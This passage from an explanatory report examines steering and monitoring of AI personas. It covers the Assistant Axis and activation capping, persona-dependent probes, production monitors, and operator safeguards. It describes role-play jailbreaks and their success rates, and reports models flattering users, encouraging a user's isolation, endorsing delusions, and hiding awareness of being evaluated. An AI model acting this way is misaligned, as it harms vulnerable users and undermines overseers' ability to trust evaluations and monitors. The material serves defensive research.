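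The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the reading, so persona changes can be more sudden than the word "drift" suggests. A model can also return to the assistant persona when the subject changes. In one conversation, the user jailbroke Qwen by telling it to play an information broker who deals in insider tips, and its reading dropped as it gave unethical advice. The user then asked ordinary questions about investing, and the reading returned to the assistant's range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

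A low reading is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the model will do harm. Lu and colleagues had models answer one question in a role and then gave them a harmful request. Lower readings on the first answer were correlated with more harmful replies to the second (absolute correlation of 0.39 to 0.52), and models near the assistant end very rarely gave a harmful reply. But the axis measures how unlike the assistant a character is, which is a poor guide to how cruel it is. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful replies.

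### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to hold a model in its default persona, with a method they call activation capping. Despite the name, it sets a minimum. Their formula is equivalent to this one:

h' = h + max(τ − r, 0) · v

As in the formula for steering, h and h' are the activations before and after the change. The vector v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, r is the current reading on the axis, and τ is the lowest reading allowed. The formula changes the activations only when r is below τ, adding just enough of v to raise the reading to τ.

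Suppose again that a model has only three activations per token. The axis is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the activations are (0.5, 0.25, 0.3) and the minimum reading is 1. The reading is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5, which is 0.5 below the minimum. Adding 0.5 times the axis changes the activations to (0.8, 0.65, 0.3) and raises the reading to 1. Unlike ordinary steering, capping changes a token's activations only when the reading is below the minimum.

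The researchers tried several minimums and ranges of layers on Qwen and Llama. They got the best results with a minimum close to the default assistant's average reading, applied at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested this capping on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with instructions to play someone willing to answer it. It reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent, although a summary by Anthropic, which supported the research, gives roughly 50 per cent. Overall, the models did no worse on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

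That is a large benefit with little apparent downside, but more than a quarter of jailbreaks would still succeed after a 60 per cent cut, because 65.3 to 88.5 per cent succeeded without capping, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings on the same tests they reported, which may make the results look slightly better than they would on new tests.

Capping also helped in simulated conversations with vulnerable users. Without it, Qwen told a user who had decided to stop talking to other people, "I will be with you forever". Given the same messages with capping, Qwen was still supportive but encouraged contact with others. In another conversation, the capped model no longer endorsed a user's growing delusion that they had discovered a new kind of mind.

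The information broker is the nearest example to a sadistic persona. With capping, Qwen still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives. Because the broker is greedy rather than cruel, a better test would be to cap the model that Berg and Lulla made callous, which was also Llama 3.3 70B. Capping might work there, since "narcissist" is one of the roles least similar to Llama's default assistant. But steering might make a model callous without moving it far along the Assistant Axis, and capping would then have little effect.

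The tests of ability also don't measure role-play or fiction, the uses that capping is most likely to harm. Requests for a literary voice lower the reading, so capping could make a novelist's characters blander or weaken a persona that an operator deliberately chose.

Capping also assumes that the default assistant is worth preserving. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was a fault in its default persona. A minimum based on that model's ordinary answers would not have corrected the flattery and might have made it harder to remove.

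### Languages other than English

Lu and colleagues calculated both the axis and the minimum from English text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted the axis separately in 31 languages, using Qwen3 32B and fewer roles and questions. It measured how closely each axis matched the English one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

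Spanish was the closest, at 0.91, and Swahili the furthest, at 0.38. Two separate extractions in English agreed at 0.97 and two in Swahili at 0.89, so random variation can't explain most of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the prompts and no person checked the translations, which could matter most in languages with little training text.

The smaller a language's share of a large collection of web pages, the less its axis resembled the English one (a correlation of 0.77) and the less distinct its default assistant was from other characters (a correlation of 0.90). Chinese was an exception, with the most distinct assistant of all but an axis unlike most of the others. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese assistant may include an element of rule-following that the English one lacks, since Qwen models avoid some political topics in Chinese.

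The default assistant's average reading was above the English minimum in English but below it in all thirty other languages, and the gap tended to be widest in the languages with the least text. A cap calibrated in English would therefore alter ordinary answers in Swahili. Yoo and colleagues measured the readings but did not test how capping changes the answers, so it could make them safer, clumsier or both.

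The English axis worked better in other languages than one would expect from the low similarity scores. In nine languages, the researchers combined harmful requests with a prompt telling the model to play an unscrupulous character, and 51 per cent of the answers gave clear, useful help. Strong steering towards the assistant cut this to about 23 per cent, and the English axis worked about as well as the language's own. With gentler steering, the language's own axis did better by 1.8 percentage points. An operator could probably use the English axis for many purposes, but would need to set the minimum separately for each language.

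### Readings that depend on the persona

A change of persona can also make a detector less accurate. Researchers normally extract a trait vector while the model is in its default persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, repeats the extraction under other, prompted personas and reports that the model represented the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under each one. These differences accompanied differences in how the vectors steered the model and how well detectors worked. The paper warns that detectors may get worse as a model moves away from the default assistant, which is when an operator most needs them.

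Other directions carry over between personas, but what they indicate can change. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models choose between pairs of tasks and trained a probe to predict the models' preferences from their activations. When Gemma 3 27B was in its default persona, the probe gave lower readings for responses that fulfilled harmful requests than for harmless ones. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, the order reversed. The probe seems to measure what the current persona favours, so a high reading is reassuring only if that persona has good preferences.

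The probe carried over only partly to the evil persona, as its predictions correlated with that persona's preferences at 0.24, compared with 0.87 for the default persona. The 0.24 correlation is still notable because the evil persona's preferences tended to be the opposite of the assistant's, so a probe that only predicted the assistant's choices would have had a slightly negative correlation.

Steering along the same direction could amplify whichever persona was active. It appeared to make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but did not measurably make the default assistant more evil. An operator who tested such a vector only on the default assistant might conclude it was safe, and then strengthen a harmful character that a user had created with a prompt.

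These results suggest that operators should read the Assistant Axis and the trait vectors together. When the axis shows that a model has left its default persona, they should put less trust in a low trait-vector reading for cruelty or sycophancy and examine the model's answers directly.

### Monitors in use

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Reading activations has become more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so a monitor that reads only its written reasoning may miss more.

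*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations into text. One copy of the model writes a description of the activations, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Both copies are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Because nobody has to choose a list of traits in advance, the tool could reveal a persona that no one had thought to look for. But the training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

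OpenAI also uses activation probes, as the first of four layers of monitoring for its internal use of its models (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). The other layers are a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation, and people then respond to the findings. Layers help because a reviewer that reads the text may notice a cruel answer that a probe missed. They help less if the reviewer sees only what the probes have flagged, so a company should also send it a random sample of everything else.

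These monitors look for misbehaviour in general, and a changed persona is only one possible cause. How much they would catch is uncertain. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

### Safeguards for operators

Besides monitoring, operators could disclose that steering is on, get consent for persuasive uses, limit steering strength, log the settings, and repeat safety tests after every change. They could adopt these rules themselves, or a regulator could impose them.

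Disclosing steering would help the user of a companion app whose manner changes overnight. It appears to offer little protection against persuasion, since the labels in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues had no significant effect. Users told only that steering is on would also have to guess what it changes. Anthropic suggests that trait readings could be useful to users, since a high reading for sycophancy would warn them that they may not be getting a straight answer. Such readings would be more informative than a simple notice, provided they are accurate for the persona in use.

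Requiring consent for persuasive uses would let people refuse them. A bookshop would have to ask customers before its chatbot promoted sponsored titles, and those who declined would get neutral descriptions. But the rule would not cover harm that nobody planned as persuasion, such as GPT-4o's flattery or the extra errors made by models trained to be warm. It would also do little to protect a small child whose toy urges them to keep playing, or people who read posts by false personas and have no dealings with the operator.

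A limit on steering strength would prevent the garbled text that appears at high settings, but it wouldn't fix cases where steering pushes readable answers in the wrong direction. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) treats these cases as a separate failure. Nelwan and Wicaksono steered two small models at a fixed strength to make their yes-or-no answers match a trait. When they used an existing method to choose which three layers to steer, one model, Aya, moved 6 to 9 percentage points away from the intended answers on three of the six traits. Each of these figures comes from only 17 to 32 questions.

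A single limit on steering strength wouldn't suit all models, since they respond differently to the same strength. It could also fail to stop the cooperative persona, which made Llama 3.1 8B answer most harmful requests at a moderate strength. And it wouldn't apply to instructions, which made Llama 3.3 far crueller than steering did.

A log should record each system prompt, vector, strength and layer, with the time of every change, to help investigators find the cause of a failure. xAI traced Grok's antisemitic posts by comparing versions of its instructions. A log would let an outside auditor do the same for steering vectors, which don't appear in the prompt, but someone other than the operator should hold a copy. The log would not prevent failures by itself, and its entries could be misleading, since the cooperative persona would be recorded as "conscientious" and "agreeable". It would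 also miss drift, in which the persona changes while the settings stay the same.

Repeating safety tests after every persona change would catch the most problems. If the operator tested the persona using the same method as in deployment, the tests could reveal that a cheerful manner had made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, or that steering was dangerous where a written description was not. The tests should also cover subjects unrelated to the change. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five small models on bad advice in one subject, such as medicine, and found that they also gave unsafe advice in others, such as home repairs. The rate of unsafe advice in one subject predicted the rate in another, although less accurately for models not used to fit the relationship.

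Sycophancy spread almost completely to other topics, so a model that learned to flatter people about legal questions flattered them nearly as much about money and sport. Training only the last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice but not of sycophancy. An operator that trains a persona on its own customer chats therefore can't assume the effect will stay within its line of business.

Retesting would still miss whatever the tests leave out. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o, and single-question tests can't detect drift in a long conversation. Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it used the tool described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and found signs that the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Operators should therefore combine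 tests before release with checks on a sample of real conversations, while protecting users' privacy.

### Open-weight models in private hands

None of these safeguards binds someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. That person is both operator and user, so there is nobody else to inform or ask for consent, and no outsider sees the settings. Limits and monitors are separate software that the person can choose not to run. The companion laws in California and New York don't cover this use either, because they apply to services offered to others. Much private use is harmless and needs no supervision, such as when a novelist has a model play a sadist.

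More safeguards apply when the persona reaches other people. Anyone who offers it to the public as a companion app becomes an operator with legal duties, and fraud and harassment are illegal whatever tool the offender uses. Survey companies can check how respondents type, and social networks can look for suspiciously coordinated accounts, without needing access to the model. These checks detect automated or coordinated behaviour, so they wouldn't catch one person who uses a cruel or manipulative persona to write private messages.

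The developer has the most influence before release, since it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. It can make misuse harder, though not prevent it, by testing the model under steering as well as under prompts, publishing the results, and training the model to apply its safety rules while it reasons. That training gave gpt-oss-20b some protection even under steering, but not against retraining.

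Researchers can also make defensive tools easy to get. Lu and colleagues have published their code, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their translation tool for popular open models. A small company that hosts its own AI companion or tutor could use them to check the model's persona without building a monitor from scratch.
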